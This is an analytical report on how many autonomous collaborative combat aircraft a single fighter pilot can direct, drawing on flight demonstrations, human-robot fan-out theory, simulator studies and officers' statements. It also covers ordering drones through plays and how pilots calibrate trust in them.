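The Navy's Joint Simulation Environment at Patuxent River in Maryland puts pilots in realistic cockpits inside domes that display the surrounding sky. In one demonstration, F-35 pilots used touch-screen tablets to control several CCAs while fighting what the Navy called complex threats (NAVAIR's *F-35 pilots and Navy Collaborative Combat Aircraft hone tactics*). NAVAIR did not publish any results or say how many CCAs each pilot controlled, so the largest number one pilot has controlled in a government simulation is unknown.

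The secrecy is unfortunate because a simulator is the natural place to look for a limit on how many aircraft one pilot can direct. Testers can add aircraft until the pilot starts to make mistakes, without risking a collision, and repeat the same fight with a different crew. According to NAVAIR, pilots can fly more missions there in a week than on outdoor ranges in a year. The Navy also planned to add the E-2D Hawkeye, a radar plane, and the EA-18G Growler, a jamming aircraft, to the simulator during fiscal year 2026. It could then rehearse something close to the invented mission, with an F-35 instead of the F-22.

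The highest number of aircraft directed by one person comes from a company simulation, which is also the least documented. Lockheed Martin has not published what its eight aircraft were doing at the trade show in 2024, whether an enemy opposed them, or whether the person at the tablet was also flying a simulated fighter. The Air Force probably has better evidence from its own simulations, but its ratio of aircraft to pilots is classified, so outsiders can't compare it with Lockheed Martin's.

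### The record side by side

The first eight rows below cover live or simulated events in which a person directed drones from a crewed aircraft or its cockpit. The ninth is Lockheed Martin's trade-show demonstration, and the last four cover related CCA flights and exercises.

| Date and place | Who gave the orders | Autonomous aircraft | Interface | Opposition | Run by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
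| Announced July 2022, Point Mugu | Super Hornet pilots, in flight | 3, type undisclosed | Tablet | Combat-like scenarios | Navy, with companies |
| 2024, Iowa flights | Battle manager in an L-39's back seat, in flight | 2 L-29s | Touch screen | 2 mock enemies | Lockheed Martin and University of Iowa |
| Undated, Eglin | F-16C and F-15E pilots, in flight | 2 XQ-58As each | Not given | Air combat training scenario | Air Force, with Navy |
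| 21 October 2025, Nevada | F-22 pilot, in flight | 1 MQ-20 | Tablet | Mock mission | Companies |
| 13 February 2026, Edwards | F-22 pilot, in flight | 1 MQ-20 | Tablet | Simulated threats | Air Force and companies |
| Announced 27 May 2026 | F-35 pilot, on the ground | 1 MQ-20 | Tablet and satellite link | None described | Companies, with Air Force |
| Early October 2026 | F-22 pilot, in flight | 1 YFQ-44A | Commands from the cockpit | Simulated combat tasks | Air Force, with Anduril |
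| Undated, Patuxent River | F-35 pilots, in a simulator | "Multiple" CCAs | Tablet | Complex simulated threats | Navy |
| September 2024, trade show | Person at a control station | 8, almost certainly simulated | Tablet | None described | Lockheed Martin |
| April 2026, Edwards | No fighter pilot reported | YFQ-44A, number not given | Not given | None described | Air Force |
| July to September 2026 | Not the accompanying fighter pilots | YFQ-42A and YFQ-44A | None in the fighters | None described | Air Force and companies |
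| Reported November 2026 | Hivemind software coordinated the group | Several CCAs | Not given | Tactics against distant aircraft | Shield AI software on CCAs |
| December 2026, Florida | Results not yet public | 2 YFQ-42s and 2 YFQ-44s | Not yet public | Attack on enemy air power planned | Air Force |

Neither the services nor the companies have publicly described a flight in which an enemy, real or simulated, jammed the link between a fighter pilot and the drones. In the invented mission, the pilot's job is hardest when that link is jammed. Emerald Flag would be a reasonable place to test this, given the exercise's focus on networks, but Bartlett's questions for the first visit were more basic. He wanted to know whether the radio and the button a pilot pushes to say "target" worked properly.

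## How many aircraft one pilot can direct

How many aircraft one pilot can direct depends on how long each aircraft can run unattended, how long each order takes, and how much attention the pilot can spare from flying and fighting. With plausible figures for these, a pilot could manage eight aircraft on a quiet patrol but far fewer once enemy fighters close in. In the most relevant public experiments, German military aircrew directed small groups of uncrewed aircraft from a simulated fighter and never felt overwhelmed, but flying the fighter took little of their effort.

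### The arithmetic of attention

The basic theory comes from work on ground robots. In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich start from the idea that a robot performs worse the longer its operator ignores it. Neglect time (NT) is how long the operator can ignore the robot before its performance falls below a set minimum. Interaction time (IT) includes the time spent working out what has gone wrong, deciding what to do and entering the command. Olsen and Goodrich prefer the term "interaction effort" because most of it is thinking, which is hard to time.

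Each robot takes up this fraction of the operator's time:

IT / (NT + IT)

Fan-out is the number of robots that would fill all of the operator's time:

fan-out = (NT + IT) / IT = NT / IT + 1

An aircraft that needs 5 seconds of attention and then runs alone for 95 seconds takes up 5% of the operator's time. An operator with no other tasks could direct 20 of them.

A fighter pilot has plenty else to do. If the pilot can give the CCAs only a share *s* of the available time, *N* aircraft will fit into that share only if each can run unattended for at least:

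NT = N × IT / s − IT

If a pilot directs eight aircraft, spends 5 seconds on each interaction and has 40% of their attention available for directing them, each CCA would have to fly, search and avoid danger on its own for 8 × 5 / 0.4 − 5, or 95 seconds, between interactions. These inputs are illustrative, since no air force has published measured values for a CCA. The table keeps the pilot's share of attention at 40% and varies the number of aircraft and the time per interaction.

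| Time per interaction | Time alone, 2 aircraft | Time alone, 4 aircraft | Time alone, 8 aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 20 seconds | 45 seconds | 95 seconds |
| 10 seconds | 40 seconds | 90 seconds | 190 seconds |
| 20 seconds | 80 seconds | 180 seconds | 380 seconds |

Five seconds is enough to confirm a suggestion on a screen, but probably too short to find out why an aircraft has turned the wrong way. If a typical interaction takes 20 seconds, each of the eight aircraft has to operate without the pilot's input for more than six minutes.

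Neglect time also depends on the situation. Olsen and Goodrich point out that the same robot needs help sooner when it crosses a field with more obstacles. A CCA circling in empty sky might need nothing for ten minutes, but it might need a decision within seconds of meeting an enemy fighter. A claim that one pilot can control eight aircraft therefore means little without a description of what the aircraft are doing.

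More autonomy usually lengthens neglect time, but it can also lengthen interaction time. Olsen and Goodrich give the example of a robot that reasons well for long periods but needs its instructions in formal logic, which take more time to write than the robot saves. They also warn that a robot may seem to be doing well while it heads quickly into a dead end. A CCA could likewise report no problems while it flies towards a place the enemy has already left.

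The formula gives a much more favourable result if the pilot directs groups rather than individual aircraft. In the invented mission, the F-22 pilot could treat the four missile carriers as one unit, the two sensor aircraft as another and the two jammers as a third. With three units to direct, each has to run alone for only 32.5 seconds. This is the best argument that eight aircraft per pilot is plausible, but it holds only while the groups stay together. If a missile carrier goes silent, the pilot has to deal with it separately while directing the other three as a group.

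### When several aircraft need attention at once

The calculation so far assumes that the aircraft need attention one at a time. In the invented mission, enemy fighters arrive from two directions as the jamming starts, and all eight CCAs could need the pilot at once. If the pilot does nothing else and spends 5 seconds on each, the last one waits 35 seconds. Jets closing on each other at 600 metres a second cover 21 kilometres in that time.

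Even this is optimistic, because the pilot can't stop flying in the middle of an attack. If 60% of the pilot's attention stays on the F-22, an interaction that needs 5 seconds of full attention takes 12.5 seconds. The last CCA then waits 87.5 seconds, during which the jets get more than 52 kilometres closer to each other.

Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added waiting time to the theory. An aircraft may wait in a queue while the operator deals with another one. It may also wait because the operator has lost track of events and hasn't noticed that it needs help. Cummings and Mitchell add up these two kinds of delay as WT and put the total into the formula:

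fan-out = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

If each CCA in the example waits an average of 5 seconds for the pilot's attention, as long as the interaction itself takes, fan-out falls from 20 to 10.5. A pilot with 40% of attention to spare can then direct four aircraft instead of eight.

Cummings and Mitchell measured real delays by having 12 people each supervise four simulated aircraft attacking enemy air defences. Most were officers or officer cadets, and nine had flying experience, averaging 120 hours. The aircraft flew themselves along planned routes. The operators changed the plans when something unexpected happened, and most also had to arm and fire the weapons. Each person completed two half-hour sessions, one with seven events that required a new plan and one with 13.

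The participants used four versions of the software, with three people on each. The simplest showed the schedule as a table of text, and another showed it as a timeline. A third warned of busy periods ahead and suggested how to avoid them. The most automated version armed and fired the weapons unless the operator stopped it within 30 seconds.

Including the waiting times cut the predicted number of aircraft per person by 36% to 67%. The most automated version had the smallest reduction, but even that was more than a third. Problems that operators had not noticed accounted for 63% of all waiting time in the easier session and 72% in the harder one.

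Users of the version with suggestions unexpectedly became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they stopped watching the aircraft, and queues built up in the harder session. A cockpit display that keeps offering an F-22 pilot better plans could have the same effect. With only three people per version, the exact percentages are unreliable, and Cummings and Mitchell warn against applying them to other tasks. They present their formula as an upper limit on how many aircraft a person can manage, not as a prediction.

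The operator's own judgment can reduce the number further. *Fan-Out Revisited* (2025) distinguishes how long a robot can operate alone from how long its operator believes it can. In the study's experiment, the two most common fan-out models overestimated how many robots people managed. The result fell further below the theoretical limit as the gap between the operator's belief and the robot's ability widened. If an F-22 pilot checks a CCA every 45 seconds when it could safely run for 95, its effective neglect time is 45 seconds. With the other inputs unchanged, that pilot can direct four aircraft. Experience with the aircraft could raise the number without a software change.

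### What people manage at a desk

Cummings and Mitchell cite earlier simulations in which one seated operator controlled between one and 12 aircraft, depending on how autonomous the aircraft were. They also cite evidence that performance drops markedly once an operator is busy more than 70% of the time. A sensible limit on the number of aircraft would therefore leave at least 30% of the operator's time free.

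One study of delivery drones seems to contradict any low limit. For *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation*, Adams, Sanchez and colleagues (2024) worked with the delivery company Wing to test six of its pilots in hour-long simulations of flights around Dallas. Each pilot supervised 25 to 30 drones in one session and 80 to 100 in another. Crewed aircraft entered the area during both sessions, and bad weather arrived near the end. The researchers estimated workload using wearable sensors that tracked the pilots' heart rate, eye movements and speech. Workload stayed mostly in the normal range and did not rise significantly with the number of drones. Adams and colleagues conclude that the results "debunk the traditional theory" that more aircraft mean worse performance.

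The results rule out a universal ceiling but are compatible with the fan-out formula. Wing's drones handle almost everything without help, so their neglect time is very long. When the weather turned bad, the pilot was supposed to pause the whole operation, and that one decision covered every drone in the air. An F-22 pilot under attack can't pause the battle, and may need to give a jammer and a missile carrier different orders.

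In field trials of robot swarms run by DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, one supervisor directed about 100 ground and air robots. The supervisor completed the missions but repeatedly exceeded the threshold for overload. The DARPA result is probably the better guide to combat, because the robots worked outdoors, against opposition and with equipment that failed. It also suggests that a person can complete a mission while overloaded for part of it, though this is riskier for a pilot who is also trying to avoid a missile than for someone seated on the ground.

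Results like these are more useful for comparing systems than for deciding how many aircraft a fighter pilot can direct. A seated operator can give the drones full attention, and a mistake loses only a drone. The pilot has to fly, watch for threats, talk on the radio and sometimes turn hard enough to make a touch screen difficult to use. *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (Chen, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) cites a review of 76 studies of people working with autonomous systems, most of them done in laboratories and of limited relevance to real conditions.

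Air forces select and train fighter pilots for this kind of divided attention, while most of the people in the laboratory had little practice. A pilot at the scene may also understand the fight better than somebody at a desk. But these advantages are unlikely to make up for the loss of more than half of a person's attention. The number of aircraft people can direct in desk tests should therefore be treated as the most a pilot could manage, until a cockpit test shows otherwise.

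### Pilots in a simulated fighter

The University of the Bundeswehr Munich, which belongs to the German armed forces, has run the public experiments closest to the CCA pilot's job. Its studies include measurements, unlike the reports of the American flights.

*Experimental evaluation of tasking and teaming design patterns for human delegation* (Heilemann, Lindner and Schulte, 2021) reports experiments with eight experienced German Air Force aircrew, four from the Eurofighter and four from the Tornado. In the first experiment, each directed three armed uncrewed aircraft from a simulated single-seat fighter. Their targets changed during the mission, and enemy missile sites appeared without warning. The participants planned some missions by hand, while in others software fitted each new task into the aircraft's schedules.

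For most tasks the software made little difference, saving an average of 0.9 seconds per order after the researchers excluded orders that took more than 20 seconds. Most of those slow orders came from planning by hand when one aircraft's task depended on another's. In a fight, tasks depend on each other all the time, so the 5 seconds in the worked example may be too short for a pilot without such software. Giving an order to a whole team took 9.5 seconds less, on average, than giving each aircraft its own task.

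The software also seemed to help participants find and correct errors faster. They took about 20 seconds per error with it and about 180 seconds when planning by hand, but there were only five errors in all.

In the second experiment, the aircrew each flew six complete missions, some in heavily defended airspace, with varying mixes of uncrewed aircraft and swarms. None felt overwhelmed at any point. Giving orders and monitoring the mission took about as much effort with a swarm as without one, because the pilot gave orders to the swarm as a whole. This supports the idea that a pilot's limit depends more on the number of units to direct than on the number of aircraft.

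Heilemann and colleagues made the job easier in the simulator by assuming that flying a future fighter would take very little effort and by automating much of the radar work. They expected directing the uncrewed aircraft to be about as complex as it is in a ground station. The participants used the autopilot more than 70% of the time. They also trusted the uncrewed aircraft and rarely checked on them, which worked because the aircraft seldom failed. Heilemann and colleagues recommend adding failures to future tests. They also found that giving orders could take too long in the most urgent situations.

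In earlier work at the same university, the aircraft had more independence. Up to five divided a complex team task among themselves, and the pilot gave only the overall order. Pilots then found it harder to follow and control what was happening, and they became complacent. Long neglect times can therefore make a pilot more likely to overlook an aircraft in trouble, and such oversights were the main source of delay in the experiment by Cummings and Mitchell.

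In the Munich doctoral thesis *Assistierte auftragsbasierte Führung von unbemannten Luftfahrzeugen aus dem Kampfflugzeugcockpit*, Dudek (2025) looked more closely at what goes wrong. Ten German fighter pilots, averaging 785 hours in fighters, each directed three uncrewed aircraft. They had to destroy two ballistic missile launchers and then support troops on the ground. Afterwards each pilot reviewed a replay with the researcher and explained what he had been trying to do.

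The pilots used the controls correctly in 178 cases and wrongly in 39. In 22 others they ignored a function that would have helped. Dudek often counted a run of correct orders as one case, so the error rate per order was lower than these figures suggest. Most of the errors had little to do with having too many aircraft. Sixteen came from a default altitude that put the aircraft above the clouds, where they couldn't photograph the ground. In nine cases the software gave a task to an aircraft the pilot would not have chosen, and in five of those it picked the pilot's own fighter.

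Errors like these take time to notice and correct, which lengthens the interaction. They would also become more frequent as the number of aircraft grew, and better default settings would remove many of them. The neglected functions are harder to explain. In ten of the 22 cases the pilot hadn't thought of the function. Dudek suggests that pilots may have had gaps in their training or been too busy to consider other options.

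Dudek's pilots could also keep their own fighter out of the fight and use it only as a command post, a choice that an F-22 pilot protecting a radar plane may not have. The two studies are good evidence that a trained pilot can direct about three capable, reliable aircraft while the fighter largely flies itself. They don't support the claim that one pilot can direct eight separate aircraft in a fight with failures, jamming and hard manoeuvres.

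### The dispute over overload

American officers have described the problem differently. In January 2025, Kunkel based his case for larger ratios on "simple autonomy, simple algorithms, a little bit of AI sprinkled in", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The Air Force had expected to need far more complex software.

A year later Lt. Col. Matthew Jensen, who commanded the Experimental Operations Unit, described a heavier load. He said on an Air & Space Forces Association (AFA) panel that, from what his unit had seen so far, the mental burden of managing other aircraft in a formation "is quite high" (AFA's transcript, *Integrating CCAs into the Operational Force*, 2026). He expected it to fall as the autonomy improved. On the same panel Brig. Gen. David Epperson, who led the Air Force Warfare Center, said his staff were still using wargames to work out how many CCAs to pair with crewed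 aircraft.

Lt. Gen. Luke Cropsey, a senior officer in the Air Force's acquisition office, gave the strongest warning on 1 December 2026. He said the mental load on operators in general was "literally overwhelming" their ability to do everything the service needed. Trevithick reports that he said of CCAs, "we risk drowning people in the data once we get it all connected". He wanted pilots to face decisions simple enough to make almost by intuition.

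The three officers were partly discussing different problems. Kunkel's simple software lets each aircraft run longer without help, which raises fan-out. Cropsey worried about the information that the aircraft and other sensors send back. A CCA that needs no orders still adds tracks, warnings and status reports to the pilot's display, which take time to read and can hide an important report. An air force could therefore still overload its pilots after making its CCAs more independent.

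The three officers also had different evidence. Kunkel spoke a few months after the two CCA designs had passed their main design review, and his "bigger than we thought" could mean four as easily as eight. Jensen's unit worked almost daily with the companies that write the software, and Cropsey spoke after an F-22 pilot had directed a real CCA in flight. Jensen and Cropsey both treat overload as an unsolved problem, and their accounts deserve more weight than Kunkel's optimism because they are later and better informed. But none of the three published measurements, and Jensen may well be right that better software will ease the burden.

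### One seat or two

A second crew member is the obvious remedy, as it was for the F-4, because that person can spend far more time on the CCAs. Suppose the second person gives them 70% of the available attention, the point beyond which performance tends to suffer. At 5 seconds per interaction, each of the eight aircraft then has to run alone for about 52 seconds instead of 95. If the aircraft can run alone for the full 95 seconds, the second person could direct 14 of them.

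A second crew member would help most in a fight. When the pilot of a single-seat fighter has to evade a missile, nobody is attending to the CCAs. In a two-seat fighter, the second person can keep directing them, although hard turns make that difficult. The second person can also notice that an aircraft has gone silent while the pilot is watching the enemy.

There is little direct evidence. *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* (2023) describes an early simulator study in which test pilots tried advanced cockpits for military helicopters. Flying alone raised their workload despite the new equipment. This is a reason not to assume that better displays can replace a crew member. But helicopter pilots often fly low among obstacles, which takes more continuous attention than flying a modern fighter at altitude. The flights at Eglin would be a closer comparison if the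 Air Force published figures for the two crews.

The case against a second seat is mainly practical. The F-22 and F-35 have only one, and adding another would require an expensive redesign. The Air Force already has the two-seat F-15E, but it isn't a stealth aircraft and would have to stay further from enemy defences. At that distance from the CCAs, it might not be able to direct them reliably once jamming started. China has avoided this choice by building a two-seat version of its J-20 stealth fighter.

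A second crew member also adds some work, because the two people have to coordinate. A pilot who turns to attack needs to know where the missile carriers are, and the person in the back seat needs to know what the pilot intends. Practised crews do this quickly, but it still takes up some of the time the second person saves.

The second person could also sit somewhere else, such as aboard the radar plane in the invented mission, with a larger screen and no fighter to fly. This would work well until the jamming cut the link between the radar plane and the CCAs. The F-22 pilot would then have to take over all eight aircraft at the busiest moment of the mission. An air force that relies on remote help therefore still needs to know how many aircraft the pilot can handle alone.

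Adding a second seat to the F-22 is not realistic. It makes sense to set a lower limit on how many autonomous aircraft a pilot directs from a single-seat fighter than from a two-seat one, and to use aircraft such as the F-15E to find out how large the difference should be.

### A ceiling that changes during the mission

Doctrine should require a ceiling on the number of aircraft per pilot for each phase of a mission. A single approved ratio would be easy to write but wrong for most of a flight, because a ratio that suited the patrol would be too high for the fight, and with one that suited the fight, the Air Force would leave useful aircraft on the ground. The table shows possible ceilings for the invented mission, assuming 5 seconds per interaction and no waiting time. All of its inputs are illustrative.

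| Phase | Pilot's attention available | Time a CCA can run alone | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight to the patrol area | 50% | 95 seconds | 10 |
| Patrol with no enemy near | 40% | 95 seconds | 8 |
| Enemy fighters approaching | 25% | 55 seconds | 3 |
| Pilot evading a missile | None | Any | 0 |

The maximum number of aircraft one pilot can direct falls quickly when the enemy arrives, because the enemy takes up the pilot's attention and each CCA can safely run alone for less time. Any waiting time would lower the number further. Giving orders to groups would help, since the limit of three could then apply to groups rather than individual aircraft.

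The zero in the last row applies to every single-seat fighter, however good its software. At some point the pilot will have no attention to give, so every CCA needs something safe and useful to do without direction. An air force that can't guarantee this for eight aircraft shouldn't send eight with one pilot, even if the pilot could direct them all when little else needs attention.

When a pilot can no longer direct every aircraft in the formation, the pilot has to shed some, which means to stop directing them individually. A shed aircraft might continue its last task within fixed limits, follow another CCA, pass to another controller or go home. The pilot needs to know the order in which to shed aircraft beforehand, because working it out during an attack would use up the attention that shedding is meant to save.

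The order in which the pilot stops directing aircraft should depend on how much harm ignoring each one would cause. In the invented mission, the two sensor aircraft could go first because they can keep searching a fixed area and sending back what they find. The jammers could follow, provided they stay in place and don't interfere with friendly radios. The missile carriers should come last because a person has to decide whether they fire. One carrier is already silent, so three remain, which is the ceiling for that phase.

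Pilots shouldn't have to judge when to start shedding. In the experiment by Cummings and Mitchell, the longest delays came from problems that operators had failed to notice, and a pilot who has lost track of two aircraft may still feel in control. Better triggers are events that anyone can recognise, such as an enemy fighter coming within a set range, a missile warning or the loss of a data link. The flight lead could set these triggers in the pre-flight briefing, as flight leads already do with the fuel level at which each pilot turns for home.

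The numbers themselves belong in TTPs, which crews can revise more quickly than doctrine. Jensen told the AFA panel that he hoped crews would one day report a fault after a flight and find corrected software on the aircraft the next morning. Such an update could change how long a CCA can run alone, and therefore how many one pilot can direct. Olsen and Goodrich suggest finding the limit by adding robots until the team's performance stops improving. An air force could run this test in a simulator after every major update, with the pilot also flying and fighting and some aircraft failing without warning.

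## How the pilot gives orders and learns what to expect

The estimates of how many aircraft one pilot can direct assumed five seconds per interaction. An order can be that short only if one command starts a whole rehearsed behaviour and the pilot already knows roughly what the aircraft will do. The Air Force has tested the commands in flight, but it has published much less about how pilots will learn what to expect, especially when the software changes.

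### One order from cockpit to aircraft

In the invented mission, enemy fighters are approaching the radar plane from two directions, and the F-22 pilot wants missile carriers in the way of both groups. The pilot selects the order on a tablet. TWZ reported that when an F-22 directed an MQ-20 drone in October 2025, the commands went from the tablet through GRACE, a module that makes it easier to add software to the F-22, and then by radio to the drone. On a CCA, the order then passes through the mission autonomy to the flight autonomy, and replies come back along the same route.

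| Step | What should happen | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | The pilot picks an order and the aircraft to carry it out | A hard turn or a hurried glance leads to the wrong choice |
| Data link | The fighter's radio sends the order | Jamming blocks it, or the enemy detects the transmission |
| Mission autonomy | Software turns the order into a task for each aircraft | The software has a different picture of the battle from the pilot's |
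| Flight autonomy | Software flies the aircraft safely | It rejects an unsafe turn, and the aircraft stays out of position |
| Acknowledgement | The aircraft accepts the order or gives a reason for refusing | The reply never arrives, or confirms only that the aircraft received a message |
| Progress report | The aircraft reports its arrival and any problems | The screen shows an old position as current, or fills up with routine messages |

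A mismatch between the pilot's picture of the battle and the aircraft's is the hardest of these failures to spot, because every component may be working. Suppose the sensor aircraft have found both enemy groups, but one missile carrier has received data on only one group. The carrier accepts the order and flies to the wrong side of the radar plane. Penney wants pilots to be able to check which aircraft supplied each piece of information on the combined display. F-22 and F-35 pilots can already do this within their own flights.

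An acknowledgement might mean that the message arrived, that the aircraft can do the task or that it has started it, and the tablet should show which. Human wingmen answer "unable" and give a short reason when they can't follow an order, and Penney argues that CCAs should do the same. If no answer comes, the pilot will probably repeat the order. This is risky when the order is relative, because an aircraft that receives "turn right 90 degrees" twice may fly back the way it came. Engineers can prevent this by numbering the orders so that the software ignores repeats, or by having the pilot specify a final heading.

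### Waypoints, goals and plays

The most detailed way to direct a CCA is by waypoint, a point on the map that it has to fly through. If four missile carriers need three waypoints each and every entry takes five seconds, the pilot spends a minute entering them on the screen. Jets closing at 600 metres a second cover 36 kilometres in that time, so the first waypoints may be out of date before the pilot has entered the last.

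The pilot could instead state a goal, such as keeping enemy fighters away from the radar plane, and let the software choose the method. That takes seconds, but the method may surprise the pilot. Penney describes an industry simulation in which a swarm of autonomous aircraft bunched together on the way to a target and accepted losses at the edges so that the aircraft in the middle would get through. This may have been sensible, but a pilot would want to know about it beforehand.

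A play is a compromise between the two. Miller and Parasuraman (2007), in *Designing flexible interaction between humans and automation*, modelled delegation to machines on a sports team's playbook. Their approach requires people and software to share a model of the work that breaks large tasks into smaller ones. Miller (2014), in *Trust and Delegation*, gives the example of the "Hail Mary" in American football, in which many players run far down the field and the quarterback throws a long pass to one of them. The players can vary their routes endlessly, but if one of them runs with the ball instead, it isn't a Hail Mary, even if it gains as much ground. The quarterback therefore knows roughly what the team will do without specifying each movement.

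In *Delegation Architectures*, Miller describes an early version for uncrewed combat aircraft. A planner chose "airfield denial" from a menu and supplied a target, a home base, a staging point and a rendezvous point. Software filled in the rest and reported if the plan was impossible, for example because the aircraft lacked the fuel to reach the target. The planner could produce a workable plan for several aircraft with as few as five selections, or add detail where it mattered. The tool was for planning on the ground before a mission, so it doesn't show how quickly a pilot could do the same in a fight. Miller's company develops the Playbook software, so he has a commercial interest in the idea.

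Penney distinguishes "directive" control, which tells a teammate exactly what to do, from "descriptive" control, which states the desired result. Flight leads use directive control with inexperienced wingmen, and descriptive control when they trust a wingman or are too busy for anything else. A pilot directing CCAs may be too busy for directive control when the software is least trustworthy, because software is most likely to misread a new and confusing situation, which is also when the pilot has the least time to correct it. A play helps because people worked out the details on the ground, but only if they foresaw a similar situation.

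Pilots will therefore need more than one way to give orders. In *Designing by Degree*, experts assessing designs for an uncrewed naval vessel judged a mix of delegation levels more realistic than a single level. The tablet used in the February 2026 flight reported by General Atomics already handled both waypoints and broader tasks. Doctrine could make plays the normal method and keep waypoints for corrections.

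### A play for the invented mission

The play below, called Drawbridge, is invented, as are its figures.

| Part | Drawbridge |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Keep enemy fighters at least 150 kilometres from the radar plane |
| Aircraft | Four missile carriers and two sensor aircraft |
| Trigger | The pilot orders it. The software may suggest it when enemy groups approach from two directions, but may not start it |
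| Action | Two carriers and one sensor aircraft move to block each group |
| Limits | Stay within 100 kilometres of the radar plane and inside the assigned altitudes. Keep enough fuel to get home. Do not fire without a person's approval |
| Missing aircraft | With three carriers, send two towards the nearer group and one towards the other, and tell the pilot |
| Reports | Accept or refuse within three seconds, with a reason for any refusal. Report when in position. After that, report only if an enemy gets past, an aircraft drops out or fuel will run short within ten minutes |
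| Cancellation | The pilot cancels the play or orders another. After a simple cancellation, the aircraft return to their patrol positions |

In the invented mission, one carrier has already gone silent, so the line on missing aircraft applies at once. Without that line, the software would have to ask the pilot how to divide three carriers between two threats, just when the pilot was busiest. The cancellation line is also needed because an order that only stops a behaviour leaves six jets with nothing to do.

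The reporting rule follows a hospital practice that Miller describes. An anaesthetist supervising several colleagues reviews their plans, hears occasional updates and allows interruptions only for significant departures from the plan. But in the air, silence could mean that all is well or that the link has failed. Each CCA should therefore send a small automatic signal that keeps its symbol lit on the pilot's screen, and the symbol should change when the signal stops.

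Miller lists five things a supervisor can give a subordinate: a goal, a plan, things to avoid, things to include and a policy that ranks outcomes. Drawbridge has no such policy. If enemy fighters threatened the radar plane and the F-22 at once, the software would have no basis for choosing which to protect. Commanders should make that choice before take-off, because otherwise engineers will make it for them, perhaps without realising.

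A play also depends on assumptions that nobody writes down. Miller calls them the "backplane" and points out that a football captain never has to tell players not to shoot their opponents. Unless somebody had programmed it not to, a CCA might do something no human wingman would, such as flying between the F-22 and its target because that was the shortest route to a patrol position. An air force could reduce such surprises by writing one set of standing rules that applies to all plays and adding to it whenever a CCA does something that no pilot would have expected. The list would never be complete, but pilots would have far less to remember than if every play had its own rules.

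### Tablets, switches and voice

Col. Timothy Helfrich, who manages the Air Force's purchases of fighters and advanced aircraft, told the AFA panel that while the control screen was being developed, pilots at first wanted every piece of information and control over every small action. After seeing the software work hundreds of times in simulation, they asked to see less and began giving orders that were more like plays. The change was clearest when they had demanding tasks of their own.

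Helfrich took this as a sign of growing trust, and it supports the case for plays. But he gave no measurements, and pilots might also ask for less because they have become complacent, as some did in the earlier Munich experiments. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) describes a similar loss of awareness among people who monitor automation. Testers could find out which explanation is right by adding faults to the simulation and checking whether pilots with the simpler screen notice them as quickly.

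Michael Atwood, the General Atomics vice president who found it hard to fly a jet while using a tablet, also described the effort of keeping track of another aircraft in space and time. A better screen could reduce the time a pilot spends looking down, but the pilot would still have to imagine where the other aircraft will be in two minutes. A familiar play would probably help more with that.

Companies use tablets largely because they are quick to install. Raytheon engineers told TWZ in 2022 that giving a pilot a tablet was faster and easier than changing the software that runs a fighter's displays and weapons. They acknowledged that pilots don't want another thing to look at. John Clark of Lockheed Martin said in 2024 that a tablet "may not be the end state" and that his company was also studying designs without one, according to TWZ. The F-35 already has a large touchscreen that could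 replace the tablet.

Penney argues that the controls should be part of the aircraft from the start. She cites the Sidewinder missile. Its designers first planned to use a gauge to show that the missile had detected its target. The test pilot Glenn Tierney objected that a pilot would have to look away from the enemy to read it, so the engineers used a sound instead. Penney suggests adapting switches and data link commands that pilots already use with human wingmen. But each type of fighter would need its own software changes, so there is good reason to settle the plays on tablets first.

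Pilots could also give orders by voice. Steve Fino, a former F-15 pilot working for Raytheon, said that recognising a pilot's speech was easier than building a home voice assistant because pilots use a small vocabulary set out in a tactics manual. He expected trouble when a pilot got excited and used the wrong words, or when communications were poor. The fighter's own computer could recognise the words and send a digital command, so the order wouldn't need a clear voice channel. But pilots strain to speak in hard turns and also need their voices for the radio. A sensible arrangement would let the pilot order a play by voice or switch and see the acknowledgement on a main display.

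Lockheed Martin has also proposed that the drones work mostly in the background and raise only certain tactical questions with the pilot. The pilot would give fewer orders but be interrupted more often, so doctrine would have to limit what a CCA may ask during a fight and specify what it does if the pilot doesn't answer.

### How far to trust the aircraft

Jensen said his unit had been asked whether pilots needed a guidebook and training syllabus for the tablet, and answered that it should be as easy to use as a smartphone. Cropsey made the same comparison in December, according to Trevithick. That is a good standard for the tablet's controls, but a pilot who can order Drawbridge without a manual still has to learn what six aircraft will do next and when they are likely to make mistakes.

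Trust is well calibrated when a pilot relies on an aircraft as much as its performance justifies. Penney warns that pilots who trust a CCA too little will supervise every move and lose the benefit of its autonomy, while those who trust it too much may accept strange behaviour that endangers the mission. Trust should also vary by task, because software that holds a patrol perfectly may be poor at blocking a two-sided attack.

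The officers on the AFA panel expected trust to come from repetition. Helfrich said that the software had behaved in the air much as it did in simulation, although his team was still learning how to allow for wind. Repetition is necessary, but it justifies less confidence than pilots may feel. After 300 trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1%, at 95% confidence. If each of eight aircraft failed independently at that rate, at least one would fail in about 8% of missions. Aircraft with the same software may not fail independently, because a situation that makes one fail could make all eight fail. The calculation also applies only to conditions like those in the tests.

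The first pilots to fly with CCAs are among the most skilled. Penney wants ordinary squadron pilots to train with CCAs regularly, because procedures that work only for experts may fail in a war. The Raytheon team thought using drones as mock enemies would be a gentler start, because pilots could watch them behave sensibly before having to depend on them.

Much of the calibration can happen in the briefing. Penney recommends planning tools that let crews adjust a CCA's priorities for the day and rehearse the plan in simulation to catch mistakes. Before the invented mission, the pilot could rehearse Drawbridge with four carriers, then with three, and then with one sensor aircraft reporting false positions. The briefing should cover each play's weak points as well as its purpose.

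### Asking a machine why it acted

After a flight, fighter pilots review what happened and keep asking why until they find the cause of each error. A pilot may have misread the situation, made a poor decision or carried out a good one badly. Jensen wants to debrief CCAs the same way. In early demonstrations, engineers searched the code to find out what the software had done, which was too slow for a pilots' debrief. His unit is working with MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a military research centre, on a better method. He would like to ask a large language model what the aircraft did at a given moment and why.

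A language model would be useful for finding the right moment in hours of recorded data and describing it in ordinary English, but explaining what caused it is harder. Penney notes that a CCA will combine conventional software, which follows written rules, with machine learning, whose results even its developers may not fully understand. Conventional software can record which rule it applied, but a learned program may leave only its inputs and outputs, so a language model would have to infer what connected them.

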